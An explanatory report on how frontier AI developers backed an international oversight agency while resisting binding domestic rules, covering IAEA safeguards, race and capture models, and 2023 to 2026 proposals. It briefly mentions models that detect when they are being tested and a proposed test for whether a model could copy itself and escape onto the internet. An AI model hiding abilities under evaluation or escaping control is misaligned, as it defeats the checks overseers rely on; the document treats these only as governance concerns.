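# AI developers' calls for international oversight and their opposition to binding rules, 2023 to 2026

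## What an international AI agency could do, and what makes a rule binding

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have argued with governments over who should regulate their work and how strictly. Lawmakers in the US and the EU have written AI laws, heads of government have met at AI summits, and the developers have published their own plans.

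Some of those plans seem inconsistent with what the same companies did when a law was close to passing. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three OpenAI leaders proposed a world authority for the strongest AI systems, "something like an IAEA". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear programmes to check that they aren't used to make weapons. At the time, OpenAI was also asking EU officials to narrow the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. A year later OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that passed the legislature anyway. By late 2026 OpenAI had shifted its position and was asking Congress for mandatory rules. It is still unclear whether the companies that asked for a world agency wanted enforceable limits, or liked the idea partly because such an agency might not bind anyone.

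### What the IAEA does

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in his "Atoms for Peace" speech, and it was founded in 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology, as Afina and Lewis (2023) recount in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House. Inspection was tied to that purpose. Under Article II of its Statute, the agency must "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military end. Much of its work therefore consists of promoting nuclear technology by helping members obtain materials and equipment, encouraging training and circulating technical information.

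The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, begin when a state consents by signing an agreement with the agency. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, a comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material on the state's territory or under its control. The state declares what it holds and where, and gives the agency its facility designs. Inspectors then compare the declarations with the operators' records, measure the inventory, take environmental samples, and install cameras and tamper-proof seals. Routine inspections cover only the points in a plant through which material should flow.

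A state may also accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors much wider access. The basic agreement mostly lets them check what the state has declared, while the protocol also lets them look for what it has left out. The IAEA's *Safeguards Overview* gives the usual notice under the protocol as 24 hours, or two hours for some visits to a site where inspectors are already working. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, and 47 of them had no protocol. In 2024 its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

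Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who informs the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member governments. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for supplied materials back, and the members can suspend the state's membership rights. The agency has no further powers of its own, so it cannot fine anyone, close a reactor or seize uranium. The IAEA describes safeguards as an "early warning mechanism" and as the trigger for responses by others.

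The IAEA also does not license power stations. National regulators do that, and the agency's more than 200 safety standards do not bind them. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation notes in *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* that countries use the standards in different ways. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named the IAEA as a precedent in Senate testimony in May 2023, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also credits Altman with suggesting an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates US nuclear plants. That would be a much stronger institution, because a national regulator can refuse a plant permission to run.

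### Where the ban comes from

Governments banned the spread of nuclear weapons in a separate agreement, the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office). Under Article I, states that have nuclear weapons promise not to pass them on. Under Article II, all other parties promise not to make or acquire them. Article III requires those other parties to accept IAEA safeguards, so that the agency can check that they keep their promise, and bars every party from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to them without safeguards. Article IV protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the treaty contains the commitments and the agency supplies the technical means of verifying them.

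The IAEA existed for more than a decade before there was a general ban for it to verify. An "IAEA for AI" could also exist without a treaty behind it. It might set standards and inspect the data centres of states that agreed to inspection, without forbidding anything.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, separates the agency from the treaty more carefully than most writers on the subject. Belfield's International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. It would "not seek to prevent frontier AI development but rather to promote it". The counterpart to the NPT is a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. This copies the export condition in Article III of the NPT. Members would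 also forgo "excessively risky" training runs on their own chips, which is the closest equivalent to Article II.

An AI treaty might inherit two features of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. First, the treaty counts the US, Russia, the UK, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a device before 1967. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group, the treaty doesn't require these five to accept safeguards, and they have volunteered only selected civilian facilities. An AI treaty that exempted the countries furthest ahead would exempt the US and China, where most frontier developers work. Second, any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, as North Korea did in 2003.

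Enforcement depends on the Security Council, to which the Board has now reported Iran twice. After the first report, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it refused. World powers suspended the sanctions under a 2015 deal, but the sanctions returned in 2025. In September 2026 the Board reported Iran again, by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against. The Council is unlikely to act this time, since Russia and China both hold vetoes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) and the Associated Press report in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The legal duty was much the same both times, but the permanent members had become less likely to agree to enforce it.

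### What inspectors could check in AI

Afina and Lewis doubt that any of this carries over to AI. Nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of both. AI is software that spreads easily and that people use for almost everything. They would prefer staged release and audits modeled on those of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with an international body closer to the UN's climate science panel.

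Belfield replies that this is true of the finished model but not of the training process. A frontier training run needs at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, very large amounts of electricity, and parts from a supply chain in which some steps have only one supplier. Auditors could monitor these inputs, in some designs without seeing what the chips compute. The argument assumes that the strongest models will keep needing enormous computing power, and Belfield grants that it weakens if they don't.

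Even if the assumption holds, counting chips shows that a training run is under way but reveals little about how dangerous the result will be. Rost (2026) makes this point in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Inspectors can count centrifuges, but someone testing a model can show that it has a dangerous ability and cannot prove that it lacks one, and recent models can often detect when they are being tested. So it seems an AI agency could enforce a limit on the size of training runs fairly well, but would do rather badly at enforcing a rule about what models must never do. It is also unclear who the members would be. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the academic literature, lists private companies' large role in AI among the standard objections and reports that some scholars expect a patchwork of overlapping institutions instead of one agency.

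### From declarations to prohibitions

A binding rule is a legal duty that some authority can enforce by imposing penalties or stopping an activity. Most of what people call AI governance is not binding in this sense. The table lists kinds of arrangement from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of rule | What a developer must do | What follows a breach | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Nothing; governments state shared aims | Nothing | The statement from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, which the US and UK declined to sign |
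| Voluntary pledge | Whatever it promised | Criticism | The commitments that developers made at the White House in July 2023 |
| Transparency duty | Publish or report set information | A fine | California's SB 53, under which developers must report serious safety incidents |
| Mandatory testing | Evaluate a model as the law requires | A fine or an order to fix the problem | The EU AI Act's evaluation duty for the most capable general-purpose models |
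| Licensing with power to block | Get permission before building or release | Refusal or withdrawal of permission | The FDA's authorisation of AI medical devices |
| Prohibition | Refrain altogether | A fine and an end to the activity | The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring |

The transparency duty is the first binding rule in the table, and a company can change its mind about anything listed above it. Rost gives the example of Anthropic, which revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety commitments, in May 2025. Outside observers thought the revision weakened several of those commitments, but no outside body had the standing to object.

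The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but only because developers have voluntarily pledged to allow it. Rost notes that the institute cannot compel a company to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block its release. The FDA, by contrast, controls which AI medical devices can be sold in the US. It had authorised more than 1,250 by early 2025, and it can order recalls or withdraw an authorisation. Belfield suggests that regulators could in time hold the same power over the training and release of frontier models.

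A weaker kind of rule can still burden a frontier developer more than a stronger one. The EU's ban on social scoring hardly affects a company whose business is training general-purpose models, while a reporting duty aimed at those models may affect it every month. To interpret a developer's support for "regulation", readers need to know which kind of rule it means and whom the rule would cover.

The IAEA fits several rows of the table. Its safety standards are only declarations unless a national regulator adopts them. Its safeguards resemble mandatory testing, but other bodies impose the penalties. The authority that OpenAI's leaders described in 2023 could also have restricted deployment, which is closer to licensing and goes beyond what the IAEA can do to a power station.

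### The developers and the places where rules get made

Five companies matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became important through Llama, a family of models that anyone could download. Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI and sells AI models through its cloud business. These companies have at times taken different sides on the same bill.

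Rules can come from four levels of government, and lobbying works differently at each. In the US states, companies and their trade associations testify on bills, ask legislators for amendments, and write to the governor, who can veto bills. California matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. Super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money if they do not coordinate with candidates, have also spent money on state elections.

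In Washington, companies employ registered lobbyists, give evidence to committees and comment on agency proposals. Federal rules can be short-lived. A 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. In 2024, Belfield saw this threshold emerging as a standard, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The main federal body for testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Much of the companies' federal effort has gone into preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter.

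In the EU, the Commission drafts a law and the Parliament and member governments amend it, so companies lobby all three. Lobbying continues after adoption, because technical committees and codes of practice fill in the law's details. Rost cites complaints that industry had better access than civil society groups to the drafting of the EU's code for general-purpose AI models.

Internationally, companies attend summits, sign pledges and publish proposals, but they have no legislature to lobby. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, so a company that wants to weaken one lobbies its own government. Belfield writes that in the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry, fearing the loss of trade secrets, lobbied against an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons. The United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001, for several reasons, and the convention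 still has no inspectors.

Because rules can be made at four levels, a company can nearly always answer a proposed rule by saying that another level should make it. This is called forum shifting. The argument is sometimes right, because complying with a dozen slightly different testing regimes is costly, and Belfield expects companies to want common standards for that reason. One way to judge it is to check whether the company then supports a binding rule at the level it named.

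## Why a developer might want world rules and resist domestic ones

Companies in many industries have supported regulation in general while fighting particular laws, and this isn't always dishonest. A frontier developer might want a world agency and oppose a state bill because it is in a race that it can't leave on its own. It might support a rule that it expects never to pass, since doing so commits it to nothing. It might want rules that hurt its competitors more than itself, or it might promote a distant rule to prevent a nearer one. Writers on political economy and AI governance have made a case for each of these explanations, and more than one can be true of the same company.

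### A race that nobody can leave alone

Safety work takes time and money, so a company that does less of it can move faster. Its rivals then have a reason to cut back too, and all of them may end up building riskier systems than they wanted without any of them getting ahead. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, describes this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to do better by defecting.

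This could affect a company's view of the law, as in a hypothetical example where two developers in different countries each choose whether to race or slow down.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm slows** | 3 each | Firm 0, rival 5 |
| **Firm races** | Firm 5, rival 0 | 2 each |

If the rival slows, the firm gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, the firm gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better by 2 either way, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed. More trust wouldn't help, because if the firm thinks the rival will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 3p and racing is worth 3p + 2.

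If one government forces its firm to slow down, that firm falls from 2 to 0 while the foreign rival rises to 5. A world rule, with inspectors who can verify that both firms have slowed, would raise each from 2 to 3. So a company that sincerely wants to slow down can oppose the domestic law and support the world rule without contradicting itself.

The world rule needs to be enforceable. Either firm would still gain 2 by breaking a pledge, but a penalty larger than 2 would make slowing the better choice whatever the rival did. Askell and colleagues add that companies cooperate more easily when they deal with each other repeatedly, because a cheat can expect retaliation.

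People in the industry were making this argument before 2023. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield wrote that AI operates on a global scale, which doesn't suit regulation by nation states. Askell and colleagues warned that AI companies can relocate easily, so national rules might lead countries to compete to attract them by regulating less. They also cited research in which competition between countries raised standards instead.

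In 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The worry also applies to countries. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* explains that if American companies paused and Chinese ones didn't, the same dangers might come from Chinese models.

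The example depends heavily on where the rival is. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) distinguishes races between companies, races between states, and races between state-backed companies. Most frontier developers are American, so a federal law could bind most of them. As a rough calculation, if a share s of a company's competition comes from firms under the same law, the law is worth about 3s to the company. That is more than the 2 it gets from racing when s is above two thirds. A developer that worries mostly about American rivals should therefore welcome a federal law, but one that worries mostly about China might not.

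Drug companies also gain from bringing products to market early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and the market already make safety failures expensive for them. Much of that regulation is national.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) raises a harder problem for the race argument. In its model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to improve their technology while safety advances at a steady speed. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and this risk tends to grow with the gap. The firms race if the danger is low. When it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold themselves back without government intervention. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

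A developer that considers the danger very high should therefore be more willing to slow down without a treaty than the table suggests. But the firms in the model can see each other's progress, and pacing is harder to sustain if they can hide their newest systems for a while. This seems to give a sincere developer a reason to support transparency rules, even domestic ones.

Developers who agree to slow down together also have a legal problem. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had suggested. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. This would explain why a company that wanted to slow down might ask the government for help instead of just doing it.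 But in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

### Support that costs nothing

In 2021 a Greenpeace activist recorded Keith McCoy, ExxonMobil's senior director of federal relations, talking about the company's support for a carbon tax. McCoy said nobody was going to propose a tax on all Americans, but that supporting one "gives us a talking point", according to Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021). Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism site, also reported the phrase "advocacy tool".

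Made-up numbers can again illustrate the reasoning. Suppose that a rule would cost a company 10, and that supporting it in public earns the company 0.5 in goodwill. Suppose also that the company could block the rule by opposing it, but that the rule passes with probability p if the company supports it. Support is then worth 0.5 − 10p, which is positive only while p is below 5%. The company gains 0.4 if p is 1%, but loses 1.5 if p is 20%, in which case it will probably start raising objections to the bill.

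This reasoning depends on the company being able to block the rule. If the rule will pass regardless, the company loses the 10 either way and might as well collect the 0.5 by supporting it. Companies sometimes support a bill because they can no longer stop it, so support in the last week is weak evidence of what they wanted.

An AI treaty is much further from enactment than a bill awaiting a governor's signature. A company that wanted credit for supporting regulation without soon being bound by it would praise the treaty and fight the bill, but a sincere company caught in an international race might do the same. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar habit in AI diplomacy, where everyone professes support for "responsible AI" while talk of an arms race gives them a reason to postpone or weaken actual constraints.

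The Exxon recording is less damning than it first sounds. McCoy also said that Exxon would support a carbon tax bill if someone put one forward. William Eacho, who co-founded a group that campaigns for a carbon tax, said in HuffPost that Exxon does support carbon pricing, and that McCoy might be right about its chances. People often sincerely support causes that have little chance of success, so such support is suspicious mainly when a company withdraws it as the odds improve.

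### Rules that hurt competitors more

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the companies it regulates. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process through which special interests affect state intervention. The paper also explains that AI is prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators depend on those companies for expertise.

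In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established companies support strict rules such as licensing because these keep newcomers out. *Against AI regulatory capture*, a 2026 column in The Alpena News, gives the usual American example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major airline.

Large companies can gain from a rule that costs them money, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed and so weighs more heavily on smaller competitors. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) makes this point about AI and warns that safety standards or limits on computing power could become barriers to entry. The cost of a testing programme could be minor for a large developer but put a start-up out of business.

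In 2023, critics began accusing large AI companies of seeking regulation to limit competition. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told Fortune (2023) that the big companies were lobbying to protect themselves from start-ups and open-source software. Econlib, an economics site, argued that the licensing agency Altman had proposed to the Senate would let OpenAI reduce the number of its competitors "by government fiat". Hardcore Software, a technology industry newsletter, treated a well-positioned company's call for regulation as almost by definition an attempt at regulatory capture.

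Stars and Stripes (2023) reported similar complaints from Garry Tan, head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, who warned against rules "only the largest firms can satisfy". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute feared nearly the opposite, telling The Verge that a licence could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that let the companies carry on as before.

The developers answered some of these criticisms. Altman told senators that "We don't wanna slow down smaller startups", though they would still have to "comply with things" (Fortune, 2023). He later wrote that regulation should fall on established companies with powerful models. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had already endorsed licensing by an independent government body, and the companies said that good rules would prevent harm and make the public more comfortable with AI. In an exchange on X, Amodei said that equating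 regulation with capture was "an overly simplified picture of the world", since many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a constraint on companies.

Some of the accusers had their own interests. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, which would benefit if there were no rules. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues question the sincerity of capture charges that seem to serve the people making them. They define capture more carefully than most of the public debate did, requiring both industry influence and a result against the public interest. Under that definition, a company that gets a good law passed hasn't engaged in capture, even if it profits from the law.

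Wei and colleagues also interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of the three said that barriers to entry don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost of training already keeps start-ups out. Another said that developers weren't seeking such barriers because they hadn't yet commercialised their products successfully.

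That second reason is weaker now that Anthropic has reported two profitable quarters and is preparing to sell shares to the public. There is also a historical objection. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), large technology firms have often exploited existing regulation instead of seeking new barriers.

A wish to hurt competitors doesn't by itself explain why a company would prefer world rules. A developer that wanted protection from start-ups should be happy with a domestic licensing requirement, which wouldn't need a treaty. It might oppose a domestic law that applied only to the largest developers, since its smaller competitors would be exempt. It could still favour a world rule, because that might also cover foreign competitors, including Chinese companies whose models anyone can download.

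A company can also ask the government to require what it already does. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that this lets large firms avoid new compliance costs while forcing competitors up to their level. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the same charge against Anthropic. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. However, Anthropic's practices might also be the right ones to require.

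### Keeping the law away

Developers can respond to a proposed law with their own standard. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, study companies' privacy tools, evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques as "mechanisms of legal influence". In Wei and colleagues' study, experts mentioned agenda-setting more often than any other channel of influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews. One expert said that voluntary measures such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments in effect set the agenda for regulation. If lawmakers start from what companies have already promised, they may never consider anything stricter.

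A developer can use forum shifting to avoid rules altogether, or it can push duties onto others in the industry. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* reports that Google and Microsoft wanted EU duties to fall on the businesses that build products with their models, and that large technology firms lobbied the US government to influence EU officials.

Moving safety duties from a developer to the companies that adapt its system can spare the developer, but it can also make the final product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that creates a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for use. In the model, weak safety rules for the specialist alone can have this effect. Suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance, because each can then rely on the other to do its part.

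Voluntary standards have worked in some industries. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a US chemical industry programme, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants on behalf of their operators. Researchers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the scheme and impose real sanctions. They also note that industries sometimes regulate themselves to prevent government regulation.

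Karpf applies a similar argument to Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access to a developer. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks have those supervisors only because the government requires them, and expects evaluators without government backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

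However, Amodei's plan includes government backing. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following them. A voluntary standard can be a trial for a law or a substitute for one, and it is hard to tell which until someone introduces the law.

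### Telling the explanations apart

A company with any of these motives might praise an international treaty while opposing a domestic bill. The motives lead to different behaviour when a rule is close to passing or when a government offers the company what it asked for.

| Test | Escaping a race | Cheap support | Hurting competitors | Keeping the law away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does support fade as enactment nears? | No, if the rule binds its main rivals | Yes | No, and it may grow | Yes |
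| Does the company back the rule once a government offers it at the level it asked for? | Yes | No | Yes, if competitors bear more of the cost | No, it names another level |
| Does it propose an enforceable alternative? | Yes, since rivals could break a pledge | Only a distant or vague one | Yes, and one close to its own practice | No, it offers a voluntary standard |
| Does its private lobbying match its public speech? | Yes | No | On the rule itself, though perhaps not on the reasons | No |

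A company can pass the second test without being bound by anything. If it asks for a federal law and then supports a bill that preempts state laws but creates no duties of its own, it has backed a rule at the level it named. The test only works if the federal rule is binding.

A sincere company and one that wants to hurt its competitors would both propose enforceable rules, so it helps to ask whom the rules would burden. A company looking for protection from start-ups has no reason to exempt them, and one that wants its own practices written into law won't propose anything that would slow its own work. A proposal that exempts small developers and burdens the company making it is therefore better evidence of sincerity.

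Private lobbying is the hardest to check, because disclosure records more often show that a meeting took place than what anyone said there. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support regulation in public are "often much less supportive in private", but they cite two outside publications for this and give no count. A congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two European interviewees said that large corporations may have more say over those associations. A company can therefore support a bill in its own name, or say nothing, while an association it helps fund opposes the bill.

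Bills on the same subject also differ widely. One might require developers to publish their safety plans, and another might make them liable for harm their models cause, so a company could consistently support the first and oppose the second. Amendments also complicate the test of fading support, because the bill that reaches the final vote may be worse than the one the company praised. The clearest cases are those where a bill's text stays much the same while its chances of passing rise, or where legislators accept the company's amendments and it opposes the bill anyway.

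Amodei wrote in 2026 that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the delay. A developer that resisted rules in 2023 and asks for them now may have changed its mind about the danger, or about which rules are likely to pass.

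## The 2023 proposals for an international AI agency and the voluntary pledges that followed

On 22 May 2023 OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman signed with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The post is best known for its comparison with the IAEA, but they qualified that comparison in ways that matter for judging what the company did later.

They used "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most of what people can. They thought AI could conceivably outdo experts in most fields within ten years and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They proposed three ways to develop superintelligence safely: coordination among the leading developers, an international authority, and research on how to make such a system safe, which they called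 an open question.

### Conditions above a threshold

OpenAI's leaders wanted the international authority they proposed to cover any project above a certain threshold. They left open whether the threshold would measure capability or resources such as compute, the computing power used in training. Compute is easier for inspectors to check, but a fixed compute threshold would miss more models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train with less compute. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to drop to 10^25 after two years and 10^24 after four to keep covering models of the same ability.

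Above the threshold, the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict "degrees of deployment and levels of security". That could mean limiting a model to a small group of users or, at the extreme, keeping it off the market. It could also mean requiring the company to guard the model against theft.

OpenAI's leaders didn't say the authority could stop a company from training a model. They mentioned licences only once, to say who should be exempt from them. They didn't mention penalties or say what would happen if a country refused to let inspectors in.

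Of the ideas OpenAI's leaders proposed, coordination would have slowed the companies most. Governments might set up one large project that existing efforts would join, or "we could collectively agree" to limit how fast capability at the frontier grows each year, with the new authority's backing. They gave no rate and no way of measuring capability. As an illustration, if capability could be scored and the best score would otherwise quadruple every year, a cap that allowed it only to double would hold the score to 8 times its starting level after three years, instead of 64 times. Developers would still reach 64 times after six years. A cap would therefore allow more time for safety research, but only a cap of zero growth would put any level of capability off limits, and OpenAI's leaders didn't propose one.

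In OpenAI's plan, companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries could then implement those requirements. National rules would therefore come before the world agency. A company that followed this sequence couldn't reasonably oppose a national bill on frontier models on the grounds that the world had to act first. It could still object that a particular bill was badly written or covered models too far below the frontier.

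That second objection was already in the post. OpenAI's leaders wanted companies and open-source projects to be able to build models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. They thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, so their proposal would have placed no new duties on anything OpenAI was then selling. The EU's draft AI Act was moving towards duties for models already on the market, and two days after the post appeared, Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply. OpenAI's leaders also wanted the agency to deal only with existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

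OpenAI's leaders gave two reasons for building superintelligence. They expected it to make the world much better, and they thought trying to prevent it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because the benefits are so large, the cost of building it falls every year and more and more groups are working on it. They wrote that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

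OpenAI's May 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence" suggested that tracking compute and energy use could make an international agency workable. It also argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail. These claims are a little at odds, because the same tracking would help to enforce a ban. If inspectors can find a data centre that has crossed a threshold, they can find one that has crossed it illegally. OpenAI's leaders could reply that a ban has to hold for much longer, and that more people become able to break it as training gets cheaper, while conditions on development need to bind only the few leading projects. That seems a good reply to anyone who wants a permanent ban, but it has less force against a pause of a few years, during which only a handful of companies could afford to cheat. The proposal set conditions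 on developing superintelligence and did not prohibit it.

### What Altman told the Senate

Altman had gone further in some respects when he testified to a Senate subcommittee six days before the post appeared. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he suggested that the US government might require licensing and testing before companies developed or released models above a threshold of capability. When Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator, asked whether an agency should be able to take a licence away, Altman answered, "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do".

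John Kennedy of Louisiana then asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English. Altman wanted an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, tests that a model would have to pass before release, and independent experts to audit the results. One such test would check whether the model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. When Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed for a legal definition, Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest but a capability threshold would be more accurate. He said a model might qualify if it could persuade or manipulate people, or help create new biological agents.

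Ossoff later asked Altman whether federal law should ban deploying software with certain capabilities, or only ban the acts when software carried them out. Altman said both. He also told Graham that "we shouldn't allow" drones that pick their own targets. These were quick answers to senators' questions, and he wasn't offering legislative text. But they show that he was willing, in principle, to see some capabilities and uses banned, which the post six days later doesn't mention.

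Altman was much firmer in opposing a pause. In March thousands of people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether Altman would agree to one. Altman replied that OpenAI had waited more than six months before releasing GPT-4 and had no plans to train its successor in the next six. He wanted a standard that models had to meet, "not a calendar-clock pause". He expected OpenAI to one day find something it didn't understand and need to pause, but said he had not seen anything like that yet.

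When Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that any licensing scheme could cover such a vast technology, Altman said that the licence was meant for models approaching AGI, not for the models of the time.

Altman said that the US should lead and "do things first", but that an effective system would have to be global. Because the supply chain for AI chips is concentrated and the US has power over the companies, he thought it could set standards that other countries would have to join. Graham said that no world body would work without China. Altman answered that it didn't necessarily have to be a world organisation, as long as some set of controls had global effect, which is a looser arrangement than the international authority in the post.

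The other two witnesses disagreed about the agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted existing regulators to oversee risky uses of AI and said a new agency wasn't needed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a Cabinet-level department, an international agency, and a safety review like the FDA's before a product reached 100 million people. He thought companies might support global rules because models are expensive to train and no company wants to train 190 versions for 190 countries. Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, also told senators that Altman's sincerity about the dangers was obvious in person.

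Some senators worried more about whether an agency could do the job than about the companies' sincerity. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and that he would rather let injured people sue. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, warned that the companies would easily outmaneuver an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

### Panels, laboratories and inspectors

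Other leaders proposed bodies with less power, or proposed a powerful one only after weaker ones. In October 2023, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described to the Guardian a sequence that began with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. Next would come a research centre for AI safety like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and one day an equivalent of the IAEA might audit AI systems. Only this last body would check on companies, and Hassabis gave no date for it.

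A few months later Hassabis told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI was "much bigger than any one company" and that the world needed international consensus on how to use it, ideally at the level of the UN, but he didn't mention inspectors. In 2025 he again called for a CERN-style research hub and an oversight body like the IAEA, according to DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025). By then he was also pessimistic, saying in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that rules only work when most nations agree to them and that "It seems to be very difficult for the world to do". His 2026 plan calls for a global watchdog led by the United States, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

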